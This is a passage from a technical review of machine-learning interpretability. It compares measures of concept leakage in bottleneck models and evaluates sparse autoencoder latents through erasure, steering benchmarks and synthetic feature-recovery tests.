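| OIS | low | 4.7 | 22.6 |
| NIS | low | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| MIG | high | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| SAP | high | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| DCI disentanglement | high | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The older scores hardly changed. Binning may explain the MIG result. With 20 equal bins between 0 and 1, each bin is 0.05 wide, so all 16 slots of a range fall into one bin. DCI depends on which latents a probe uses, and other latents can't improve the probe's predictions when a concept's own latent already predicts it perfectly.

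The OIS also failed to detect much of the impurity. Its formula would have given the impure code a score of about 75 if the networks had decoded every slot, so the result depends on how powerful the networks are. This matters less if the model's own final layer couldn't decode the slots either.

The researchers also trained two bottleneck models with similar accuracy on images of simple shapes. One represented concepts as probabilities and the other as *logits*, which can take any value. Replacing randomly chosen concept values with correct ones raised the probability model's task accuracy but substantially lowered the logit model's. The logit model also had higher OIS and NIS.

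### Information about the label

The OIS compares concepts only with each other, so it can miss information about the label. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure this directly. Their *concepts-task leakage* (CTL), which others call *concept-to-label leakage*, is

CTL = max(0, I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y))

where ĉ is the predicted concept, c the true one and y the label. I is mutual information and H is entropy, so each fraction is the share of the label's information that the concept carries. If the predicted concept carries 0.45 and the true one 0.30, the leakage is 0.15. For a balanced two-way label with symmetric errors, this is the difference between guessing the label correctly about 87% and 81% of the time. In the restaurant example, the true food label carries 0.38 of the information about the verdict and the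 food score carries all of it, so the leakage is 0.62.

*Interconcept leakage* (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. It is the mutual information between two predicted concepts minus that between the two true concepts, with each term divided by √(H₁H₂), where H₁ and H₂ are the entropies of the two concepts. Negative differences again count as zero. The CTL score is an average over concepts, and the ICL score is an average over pairs.

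Parisini and colleagues found several faults in the earlier measures. Concept accuracy couldn't distinguish two models that both predicted every concept and label correctly on images of 3D shapes. When given the true concepts, one model's final layer was as accurate as a layer trained on them, but the other's was 67 percentage points less accurate than such a layer. The OIS varied so much between repeated evaluations that it often couldn't separate leaky models from clean ones. It was also above zero for *hard* bottlenecks, which pass on only 0 or 1 for each concept. In this study, these models had a final layer trained separately on the true concepts. The NIS was very high for them and seemed to fall as leakage rose.

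Part of the problem with the OIS is its formula. Random errors in the networks produce differences in both directions, and squaring makes them all positive. This may be why the clean artificial code scored 4.7 rather than zero.

The researchers judged each measure by how well it tracked the drop in accuracy when a model's final layer is given the true concepts, as in the 3D shapes example. Across eight data sets, CTL's correlation with this drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was higher on every data set than that of the OIS, which ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. ICL performed less well, with a lower correlation than the OIS on three of the eight.

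CTL can still miss leakage when a concept is badly learned. If a predicted concept loses 0.1 of the label's information that the true concept carries and picks up 0.1 from elsewhere, its score is zero. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this by asking what the predicted concepts add once the true ones are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

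They estimate the two entropies by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. On artificial data, the estimate generally fell as they introduced less leakage, although it was sometimes negative, which is impossible for real information. This measure misses a different kind of leakage, the mixing of one named concept with another, because it detects only information from outside the named concepts. In the restaurant example it is zero, since the true food and service labels already determine the verdict.

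### Erasing a concept from a text model

Parisini's and Espinosa Zarlenga's groups used images and tables of numbers. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, studied text as well as speech, although they examined ordinary language and speech models without a bottleneck. They look for a concept's *subspace*, the set of directions that represent it, and train linear probes on vectors projected onto this subspace and on what remains after erasing it. This gives four measures:

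- *Retention* is the accuracy of a probe for the concept inside the subspace.
- *Leakage* is the accuracy of a probe for the same concept after erasure.
- *Purity* is the error rate of a probe for another concept inside the subspace.
- *Interference* is the error rate of a probe for the other concept after erasure.

A good result has high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference. "Leakage" has a different sense here and refers to information about a concept that remains outside its own subspace.

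For the text data, the researchers used BERT to encode short biographies with labels for two genders and 28 professions. They compared several ways to find a subspace, including logistic regression, an ordinary probe, and LEACE, a method designed to erase a concept so that no linear probe can recover it.

| Subspace | Retention (%) | Leakage (%) | Purity (%) | Interference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
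| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Profession, logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession, LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |

After the researchers erased the direction that logistic regression uses for gender, a new probe still predicted gender with 98.7% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. A direction can therefore predict a concept almost perfectly even when the model also stores that concept elsewhere.

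Erasing one concept can also damage a second, even when erasing the second barely affects the first. Removing LEACE's gender subspace barely affected profession, but removing its profession subspace raised the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%, probably because gender takes up one dimension and profession many more. In speech, enlarging the subspace for speaker identity from 40 to 700 dimensions cut leakage from 39.7% to 3.7%, but purity fell from 89.0% to 13.9% because the subspace also captured information about speech sounds.

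Unlike the OIS, purity does not correct for concepts that are related. If most nurses in the biographies are women, even a perfect record of profession gives some information about gender. Naowarat and colleagues acknowledge that good scores are impossible when the concepts are entangled. They also found that LEACE, which guarantees zero leakage on the data used to fit it, can leave a lot of leakage on new data. They did not test sparse autoencoders, because the user can't specify which concept these models should learn.

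### Hard bottlenecks and missing concepts

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three hard and three soft bottleneck models on images. The hard models had almost no concept-to-label leakage, and their concepts matched the true ones more exclusively. How much accuracy they lost depended on the data set.

| Data set | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
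|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Objects with labelled parts (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| Objects with labelled parts (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, and a classifier that used the true concepts reached about 12% accuracy. The soft models predicted the concepts with 98–99% accuracy, but they must have got most of their classification accuracy from other information. A user who saw nearly perfect concepts and mostly correct decisions could hardly guess that the concepts explain so few of those decisions.

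Hard values may not always prevent leakage. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which hard concepts also leaked, though less than soft ones. How the final layer is trained could explain the disagreement with Parisini and colleagues. If it learns from predicted concepts instead of true ones, it can exploit systematic mistakes, such as a food concept wrongly marked "no" mainly in reviews that complain about the service.

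Missing concepts were one of the main causes of leakage in the experiments by Parisini and colleagues. Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Giving concept accuracy more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it. Missing concepts are a concern for text bottlenecks that use concepts suggested by a language model, because nobody knows whether such a list is complete.

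### Do sparse concept layers leak less?

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, studied image bottleneck models that get their concept labels from large pretrained models instead of experts. Two of these, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM, have a sparse final layer. To measure leakage, the researchers rank the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. They then train linear classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on, and average how much better the classifiers do with predicted concepts than with true ones. The table gives results for 3D shapes, celebrity faces and birds, in that order.

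| Model and source of concept labels | Sparsity penalty on final layer | Leakage | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, experts | no | 0.18, 0.41, 0.10 | 0.99, 0.74, 0.75 |
| Naïve, answers from LLaVA | no | 0.14, 0.99, 0.02 | 0.20, 0.39, 0.27 |
| LaBo, similarity scores from CLIP | no | 0.81, 0.42, 0.01 | 0.28, 0.28, 0.18 |
| LF-CBM, similarity scores from CLIP | yes | 0.64, 0.53, 0.01 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.19 |
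| VLG-CBM, labels from Grounding DINO | yes | 0.06, 0.92, 0.02 | 0.24, 0.21, 0.60 |

Expert labels gave the best disentanglement on every data set. Low leakage did not guarantee good disentanglement, since LF-CBM had a leakage of 0.01 on birds but a disentanglement of only 0.19. VLG-CBM had low leakage on the shapes, but it also predicted the label badly there, so its concepts had little information to leak.

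Leakage in the two sparse models ranges from 0.01 to 0.92, which doesn't suggest that sparsity helps. The models also differ in their concept labels, so this isn't a fair test of sparsity. More fundamentally, the leakage score is computed by training new classifiers on the concept values, without using the model's final layer. As in the text bottlenecks with sparse final layers, the penalty is applied too late to change those values, so it can't affect the score. It could still reduce how many leaky concepts contribute to a decision.

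When all parts of a model train together, sparsity in the final layer might make leakage worse by limiting what that layer can compute. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage in seven of nine comparisons when a linear final layer was too simple for the task, because the concept values then had to encode what the layer couldn't compute.

A penalty on the concept values themselves would have a more direct effect, but only on absent concepts. In the restaurant example, it might set both low food scores to zero, but the final layer could still distinguish 0.70 from 0.95 and so recover the whole verdict from the food score. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would prevent this.

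*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the information that concept values carry about the input, rather than their activity, and rewards information about the label. On bird photographs, this lowered the average OIS for all six types of bottleneck tested. The score fell from 8.7 to about 6.1 out of 100 for one type trained with simulated corrections, but only from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 for a hard bottleneck with a separately trained final layer.

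The largest relative improvement, from 4.69 to about 2.0 for a standard soft bottleneck, is doubtful. Its baseline OIS and NIS, including the margins of error, are identical to those that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported for their clean artificial code, which may be a copying error. The other comparisons don't depend on this baseline. Galliamov and colleagues also found that some ordinary bottlenecks kept less information about the input than the penalized ones, yet leaked more. They conclude that compression alone isn't enough, which is a reason to doubt that sparsity alone would be.

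### Is leakage always harmful?

Leakage can make a model more accurate, as it did on PartImageNet. Debole and colleagues leave open whether one should always avoid it, and cite work in which it made models more robust to corrections by users. Parisini and colleagues accept that leakage between concepts may act as a kind of error correction, because the final layer can recover a badly predicted concept from the others. *Concept embedding models* give each concept a vector instead of a number, partly so that it can carry extra information. On the bird data, their accuracy stayed about the same when researchers removed 90% of the concepts.

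Parisini and colleagues see that last result as a warning, because a model that needs so few of its concepts can't be relying on them much. They also question whether a good response to corrections shows that a model has learned the concepts. Training for concept embedding models includes corrected concepts, and on two of five data sets the models had learned to store more information about the label in the vectors that a correction would select. A correction then improves the decision partly by giving the final layer more information about the label.

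Leakage is most harmful when people act on the concepts. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsies using concepts such as tumour grade. If the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, the model may encode the spread in the tumour grade, and a doctor who corrects the grade would unknowingly change that information too. Leakage does less harm if people only want accurate labels, but then they have little reason to use a bottleneck.

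One compromise is to give the model extra unlabelled units for whatever the concepts miss. The named concepts can then keep their meaning, but the model's predictions may depend mostly on the extra units. Parisini and colleagues recommend first training several classifiers on the true concepts, from linear to more flexible ones. If none is accurate enough, the concepts are probably incomplete, and a soft bottleneck that is much more accurate than these classifiers is likely to be leaking.

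## Testing separation by changing one latent at a time

A latent can correlate perfectly with a concept and still have no effect on the model's output. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the whole vector, but the later layers of the language model use only some of the vector's directions. For example, a past-tense latent might only indicate that the last verb was in the past tense, while a different direction determines the tense of the next verb. If both directions are active on the same sentences, correlation can't distinguish them.

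*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) contrasts two latents in a Gemma 2 model. One, in layer 8, fires on the word *primary*. Raising it had no useful effect, and at very high values the model repeated *school* over and over, as if continuing from *primary*. The other, in layer 22, was activated by words that had nothing to do with hair, but raising it made the model write fluently about a girl's hair.

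### How to change a latent

To find out what a latent controls, researchers change it while the model runs:

1. Run the model up to the autoencoder's layer and take the vector x.
2. Encode x, decode it into the reconstruction x̂, and record the error e = x − x̂.
3. Set latent i to a new value α and leave the others as they are.
4. Decode the changed code and add e back.
5. Put the result in place of x and run the remaining layers.

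Setting α to zero removes the latent, and setting it high steers the model towards whatever the latent's direction promotes. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make the change at every token.

The decoder is a weighted sum, so all the other latents cancel out and the new vector is

x + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

The intervention therefore only moves x along the latent's dictionary direction, which determines the effect of the change. Moving x in that direction can affect several concepts even if the encoder makes the latent fire on only one.

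Without the error term, the model would also lose everything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and its output could change even if nobody changed a latent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) instead run the model on the reconstruction with and without the latent, so the error is missing from both runs.

### Moving Paris to Japan

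*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether one can change a single fact about a city without changing the others. Its data cover 3,552 cities, each with six attributes such as country, language and continent, and four other kinds of entity, including Nobel laureates and verbs.

Suppose some latents seem to represent a city's country. Researchers run the model on *Tokyo is a large city* and store the values of these latents. They then run it on a prompt about Paris, overwriting the same latents with the Tokyo values. If the latents encode only the country, the model's output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The *Cause* score is the share of prompts on which the target attribute changes as intended. The *Iso* score is the share on which the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two.

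An intervention that does nothing would score about 50% on prompts the model answers correctly, because Cause would be 0% and Iso 100%. Only scores well above 50% are impressive. The table gives results for Llama2-7B.

| Method | Training signal | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole vector | none | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | none | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
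| Learned mask over coordinates | correct answers after the swap | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Learned directions | correct answers after the swap | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The autoencoder did badly, but it was a plain ReLU design with an L1 penalty, trained on only 100,000 sentences for each kind of entity. Labels also helped choose its latents, but not train them.

Country and language were one of the hardest pairs to separate. All five supervised methods had trouble with them, although language and continent could be separated. The model may derive the language partly from the country, in which case no method could change one without changing the other. A low score can therefore come from how the model stores its knowledge or from a fault in the autoencoder.

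*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for autoencoders, includes a version of RAVEL that trains a mask to choose which latents to swap. A supervised method used for comparison scored 0.87. This test leaves out the reconstruction error because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02. The error may still contain information about the original city.

The mask can select thousands of latents. When Hoang and colleagues used it to find latents for a city's country in Gemma-2-2B, it chose 12,900 of about 65,000 in a ReLU autoencoder, 2,828 in a TopK one and 3,654 in a Matryoshka one. Success on this test can therefore mean that a large group of latents encodes the country, which is a much weaker result than finding one latent for it.

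### Removing gender from a job classifier

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced two other tests in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Both delete latents and measure the effect on a probe.

*Spurious correlation removal* starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training biographies include only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. The researchers then set the latents most relevant to gender to zero and test the classifier on biographies with all four combinations. The score is

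(A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before)

where A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession without the bias. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 78% and the best possible is 95%, the score is 18/35, or 0.51.

To choose the latents, they train a gender probe with weights p and rank each latent by

(dᵢ · p) × (mean activity for one gender − mean activity for the other)

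A latent ranks highly if its direction affects the probe and it fires more for one gender. In an earlier version of the test, a person decided which latents were irrelevant to the task. The 2024 paper used a language model instead, or skipped this step. Scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81.

*Targeted probe perturbation* needs no biased data. One trains a probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker, and removes the latents most relevant to one class. The score is the average drop in accuracy for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others. If removing the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe by 25 percentage points and the other probes by 2, that contributes 0.23. (The 2024 paper used maxima instead of averages.)

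Both tests apply the probes directly to the autoencoder's output. The language model's later layers don't have to run, so the tests are fast but can't show whether the model's own behaviour changes. The probes also aren't retrained after the deletion. A new probe might still detect the gender, as Naowarat and colleagues found after erasing the direction that one classifier used.

In *SAEBench*, the main results for both tests come from removing 20 latents at a time. Scores for targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL were best when more than 400 latents were active per token, far more than usual. The researchers suspect that stricter limits force several concepts into each active latent. This fits the experiments in which setting L0 too low mixed concepts. Spurious correlation removal didn't show the same preference, though it is closely related to targeted probe perturbation. The researchers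 recommend 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise.

### Steering one of four concepts

RAVEL and the deletion tests mostly use natural text and groups of latents. Mueller and colleagues instead steered single latents on their generated sentences, where they knew the tense, voice, sentiment and domain of every example. They tested Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on 1,007 sentences. By repeating some training sentences, they could also vary how often positive sentiment occurred with the science domain.

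ReLU, TopK and SpaDE autoencoders were trained on a middle layer, and Sparse Shift Autoencoders on the final layer. These were compared with public autoencoders and with probes. The probes matched concepts best until the correlation between the two concepts reached about 0.9.

The codes looked well separated on correlational measures. Disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness were high for every type of autoencoder. Completeness was low, which is consistent with a probe generally needing about ten latents per concept. With ReLU autoencoders, the probe was still improving at 50 latents. The researchers therefore expected that steering one latent might have too little effect on its own concept but would not affect the others.

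To test this, they took the latent most correlated with each value of a concept, such as *past* or *science*, and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A probe on the final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. (If p is a probability, its log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)).) They summarized the changes with two ratios:

- *Selectivity* is the size of a latent's effect on its own concept, divided by the sum of its effects on the other concepts.
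- *Independence* is the size of the effect on a concept from its own latent, divided by the sum of the effects on it from the other concepts' latents.

Both ratios can exceed 1, and both exclude other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more scientific should make it less like fantasy. The table shows the averages, and its second column shows the correlation between positive sentiment and science.

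| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: independence | Gemma: selectivity | Gemma: independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Sparse Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Sparse Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

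The four concepts have 11 values in total, so each latent could affect seven to nine values of other concepts. If it affected all of them as much as its own, its selectivity would be between 0.11 and 0.14. The ReLU latents scored higher, at 0.29, but their typical unwanted effect is still 40–50% as large as the intended one. For the best result in the table, 0.84, it is about 15%. Some individual latents scored much higher than average, such as the most selective one in the Sparse Shift Autoencoder on Pythia, which reached 1.29.

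We can learn little about sparse codes from the ReLU results, because about half of the ReLU autoencoders' latents were active at once, compared with 2.4% for TopK on Pythia and 0.6% on Gemma. TopK was clearly more selective than ReLU in all four comparisons, which is some evidence that sparsity helps, though the two designs differ in other ways.

Stronger correlation between concepts in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective, but it could still affect the text. With an autoencoder trained on uncorrelated concepts, raising the science latent made Gemma continue *Once upon a time* with a girl who had a rare genetic disorder. With an autoencoder trained on data in which every science sentence was positive, the girl was also described as "brave".

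Part of the spillover could come from the strength of the steering. On ordinary sentences, the final-layer probes were close to chance on concepts they weren't trained for, but they might still react to a vector that has moved far outside the usual range. The choice of latent is a less likely explanation, because choosing latents by their estimated effect on the probe instead of by correlation made the effects larger but slightly less selective.

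### Why effects add up and still spill over

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00 in every reported case. The latents therefore hardly interfered with each other, despite their low selectivity.

Suppose the tense latent raises the log-odds of past tense by 3 and of positive sentiment by 1, while the sentiment latent raises the log-odds of past tense by 0.5 and of positive sentiment by 4. If the effects add exactly, steering both latents raises the log-odds of past tense by 3.5 and of positive sentiment by 5, even though each latent affects both concepts.

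More generally, suppose the rest of the model acts roughly like a fixed linear map M, and a probe with weights pⱼ measures concept j. Moving the vector by amounts a₁ and a₂ along two latents' directions changes the probe's reading by

a₁(pⱼ · Md₁) + a₂(pⱼ · Md₂)

This is a sum for any choice of directions. Selectivity is a much stronger requirement, because pⱼ · Md₁ has to be zero for every concept except the first latent's own. Making d₁ and d₂ perpendicular doesn't guarantee that, since the later layers can map both towards the same output. A penalty on overlapping directions could therefore remove all overlap and still leave latents that change several concepts.

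The near-perfect R² for the Sparse Shift Autoencoder is unsurprising. The autoencoder works on the final layer, where the probe is also applied, so there is little or no computation between them that could make the two changes interact. The results for the other designs are more informative because half of the language model lies between the steered layer and the probe. Even for these designs, R² can miss small interactions because steering strengths ranged from 0.1 to 5 times the maximum activation, which made the effects vary widely.

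### Latents that detect and latents that control

The latents for *primary* and hair suggest that detecting a concept and controlling it are different jobs. Arad and colleagues measured how often one latent does both. They first multiplied each latent's direction by the model's output weights, a technique known as the *logit lens*, to find the 20 tokens it most promotes. They then computed two scores:

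- The *input score* is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list.
- The *output score* is the change in (1 − r/V)p when the latent is raised, where p and r are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list and V is the size of the vocabulary.

The output score needs only one run on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". Of 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few scored high on both measures. Latents in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores, and latents in the last third had high output scores. Those in between were low on both.

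Some latents had two high scores, but steering with them often had odd effects. A latent for *contact* made the model write about lenses, apparently because *contact lenses* is a common phrase.

Similar evidence comes from CLIP, a model that encodes images. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) scored 65,536 latents for CLIP. About 39% were above average for interpretability and 44% for steering, but only 19% were above average for both. The expected overlap would be 17% if the two properties were unrelated, so a latent's interpretability was a very weak predictor of whether it could steer.

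A latent can also have different effects in different texts. Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent in many contexts and compared the changes in Gemma's next-word scores. The changes rarely pointed in a single direction in any of the three types of autoencoder they tested. The effects of latents for a city's country more often varied along a few directions. Latents that helped to copy a word from earlier in the prompt had scattered effects, as one would expect when the word to copy keeps changing. Such a latent can be essential to the task but useless for steering towards a particular output.

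### Comparisons with supervised methods

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders with other ways of making a model write about a concept. They took 500 concepts for each layer from the published descriptions of autoencoder latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 examples written or collected with the help of language models.

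The steered model then had to follow ordinary instructions while including the concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any 0 makes the overall score 0.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, including those of Arad and colleagues, who repeated the test and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

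| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained changes to the vectors) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction per concept) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between average vectors | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
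| Autoencoder, Arad and colleagues, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In the original test, autoencoders were worse at steering than subtracting the average vector of texts without the concept from the average vector of texts with it. They were not competitive at detecting concepts either. Arad and colleagues blame the poor steering on the choice of latents. The descriptions of the latents came from texts that activate them, which works well for finding latents that detect a concept but not for finding latents that control the output.

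Arad and colleagues report that selecting latents by output score gave a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their selected latents with the scores from AxBench. Measured against their own results for all latents, the improvement was smaller but still clear (1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31). Their unselected latents already scored higher than in AxBench, which they suggest may be due to different instructions or an unstable judge.

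The selection also makes the comparison with supervised methods uneven. The average leaves out any concept whose latent fails the filter, whereas the supervised methods were tested on the whole list. The average therefore doesn't help someone who needs one of the excluded concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen later found stronger evidence for autoencoders, but they used labelled data. Their posts came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users add tags such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a latent that was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens elsewhere. They dropped rare tags and latents with low output scores, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each. Autoencoders then steered almost as well as LoRA, but still worse than prompting. Both very sparse and less sparse autoencoders could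 steer, so there is no strong reason here to prefer a low L0.

This method, too, selects concepts that the autoencoder happens to represent well. It also needs labels, which removes much of the appeal of autoencoders. Still, its success suggests that AxBench underestimated what the dictionaries contain.

The best statistical match for a concept may be the wrong latent to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the highest-scoring latents was suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. Latents with directions close to a probe's tended to steer about equally well. The paper connects this with feature splitting and suggests adding such neighbours to the selection. This would also fit the ten or so latents per concept in the generated sentences.

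Mueller and colleagues cite MIB, a 2025 benchmark larger than AxBench, among the studies in which autoencoders generally did worse than simple supervised methods, as they did on AxBench. They also note that both benchmarks consider one concept at a time. A science latent that also made every answer more cheerful would still get full marks on AxBench, as long as the answers were fluent and followed the instructions. AxBench therefore measures how well a method introduces a concept, but hardly tests whether the method leaves other concepts unchanged.

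Autoencoders look better when compared with the model's own neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) tried to remove concepts from five labelled data sets, including news topics, emotions and parts of speech, and found that changing autoencoder latents removed them more selectively than changing neurons. Weakening a latent only when its value was typical of the target concept, instead of switching it off everywhere, worked best. It did the least damage to the model's text prediction on all but one of the data sets. This method could help when a latent responds to two concepts at different strengths, because its value can then suggest which concept is present.

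## Checks against known features and random baselines

A dictionary might score well on interpretability, probing and steering without containing the language model's own concepts. Researchers have tested for this by training autoencoders on artificial vectors with known directions and by comparing ordinary autoencoders with partly random ones.

### Planted features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate vectors with 768 coordinates from 16,384 planted *features*, which are random directions that stand in for concepts. Each vector is the sum of the features active in it, usually about 34. The most common features are active hundreds of times more often than the rarest. Two thirds of the features form trees, in which a specific feature is active only when the general one above it is, much as "poodle" implies "dog". A typical feature has a cosine similarity of about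 0.15 with the most similar other feature. The researchers estimate that a billion features would overlap this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

They trained five types of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents. They then measured how closely the dictionary directions matched the planted ones and how well each latent detected its best-matching feature, counting any positive activation as a detection.

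Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both measures, although they reconstructed the vectors poorly. Their average F1 peaked at about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly equal. *Matching Pursuit* autoencoders reconstructed the vectors best, but their latents were poor detectors of the planted features. They choose latents one at a time by finding the dictionary direction closest to the vector, subtracting its contribution, and repeating with what is left.

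Linear probes trained on the 4,096 most common features reached an average F1 of 0.974, so a single weighted sum could recover nearly all the information. Every planted feature is a direction by construction, so the autoencoders' errors can't come from concepts that lie along curves. The comparison is a little unfair to the autoencoders, since the probes had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature. The autoencoders also had only a quarter as many latents as features, which encourages hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that real dictionaries are also narrower than the set of concepts they should cover, so a good design has to work despite this.

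When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the vectors better but recovered the features less well, while the other designs reconstructed the vectors worse. This weakens the idea that a more thorough encoder would find better concepts, because a thorough search can also exploit accidental overlaps between directions. The test did not include the encoder with a hidden layer that O'Neill and colleagues tried, so the result may not apply to it.

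### High accuracy with the wrong directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made recovery easier by giving the autoencoders the correct L0 and exactly as many latents as there were features. But they put 3,200 features into only 100 dimensions, which made recovery harder. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some dictionary direction was above 0.8.

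In the first version, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders also recovered almost none. Yet these three designs each explained about 67% of the variance in the vectors. In the second version, some features were much more common than others, as in language. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered only 7–9%.

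A dictionary can miss so many features and still reconstruct the vectors fairly well partly because some features are much more common than others. In the second version, the probability of a feature ranges from about 6% down to three in a million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activity. The autoencoders recovered almost only common features and missed the rare ones, which may be the ones someone hopes to discover.

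Crowding, unlike frequency, can explain the first version. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with it. Subtracting that direction's contribution removes about an eighth of the squared length. Repeating this search 20 times would explain over 90% of the variance, even with a random dictionary. A correct L0 is therefore not enough to ensure that concepts are recovered. BatchTopK had recovered 50 concepts in 100 dimensions when its L0 was correct, but this test had 64 times as many concepts.

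### Why the rankings differ

Matryoshka autoencoders were the best design in one study and among the worst in the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test plain TopK in SynthSAEBench, so TopK's success doesn't conflict with their results.

| | SynthSAEBench | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Active features per vector | 34 | 20 |
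| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Relations between features | trees and weak correlations | none |
| Best at recovery | Matryoshka | TopK |

Matryoshka autoencoders should do better on the tree-structured features, because their nested losses discourage specific latents from absorbing general ones. When the features are independent, there is no absorption to prevent, and the small inner dictionaries only make hedging more likely.

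But this can't be the whole explanation, because TopK again did best and Matryoshka worst when Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the SynthSAEBench data. With 20 active latents, the average cosine similarity between planted features and their closest matches was 0.64 for TopK, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka.

Training settings probably matter a good deal. In a later study on the same data, most of Chanin's autoencoders had average cosines between 0.56 and 0.79, computed with a slightly different formula. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also found that Matryoshka autoencoders develop dead latents when L0 is low. They gave each nested dictionary its own loss for reviving them, which improved recovery considerably. Rankings of designs may therefore partly reflect how well each one was tuned.

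### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, where nobody knows the right directions. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the dictionary directions keep their random starting values, and the encoder learns to use them.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
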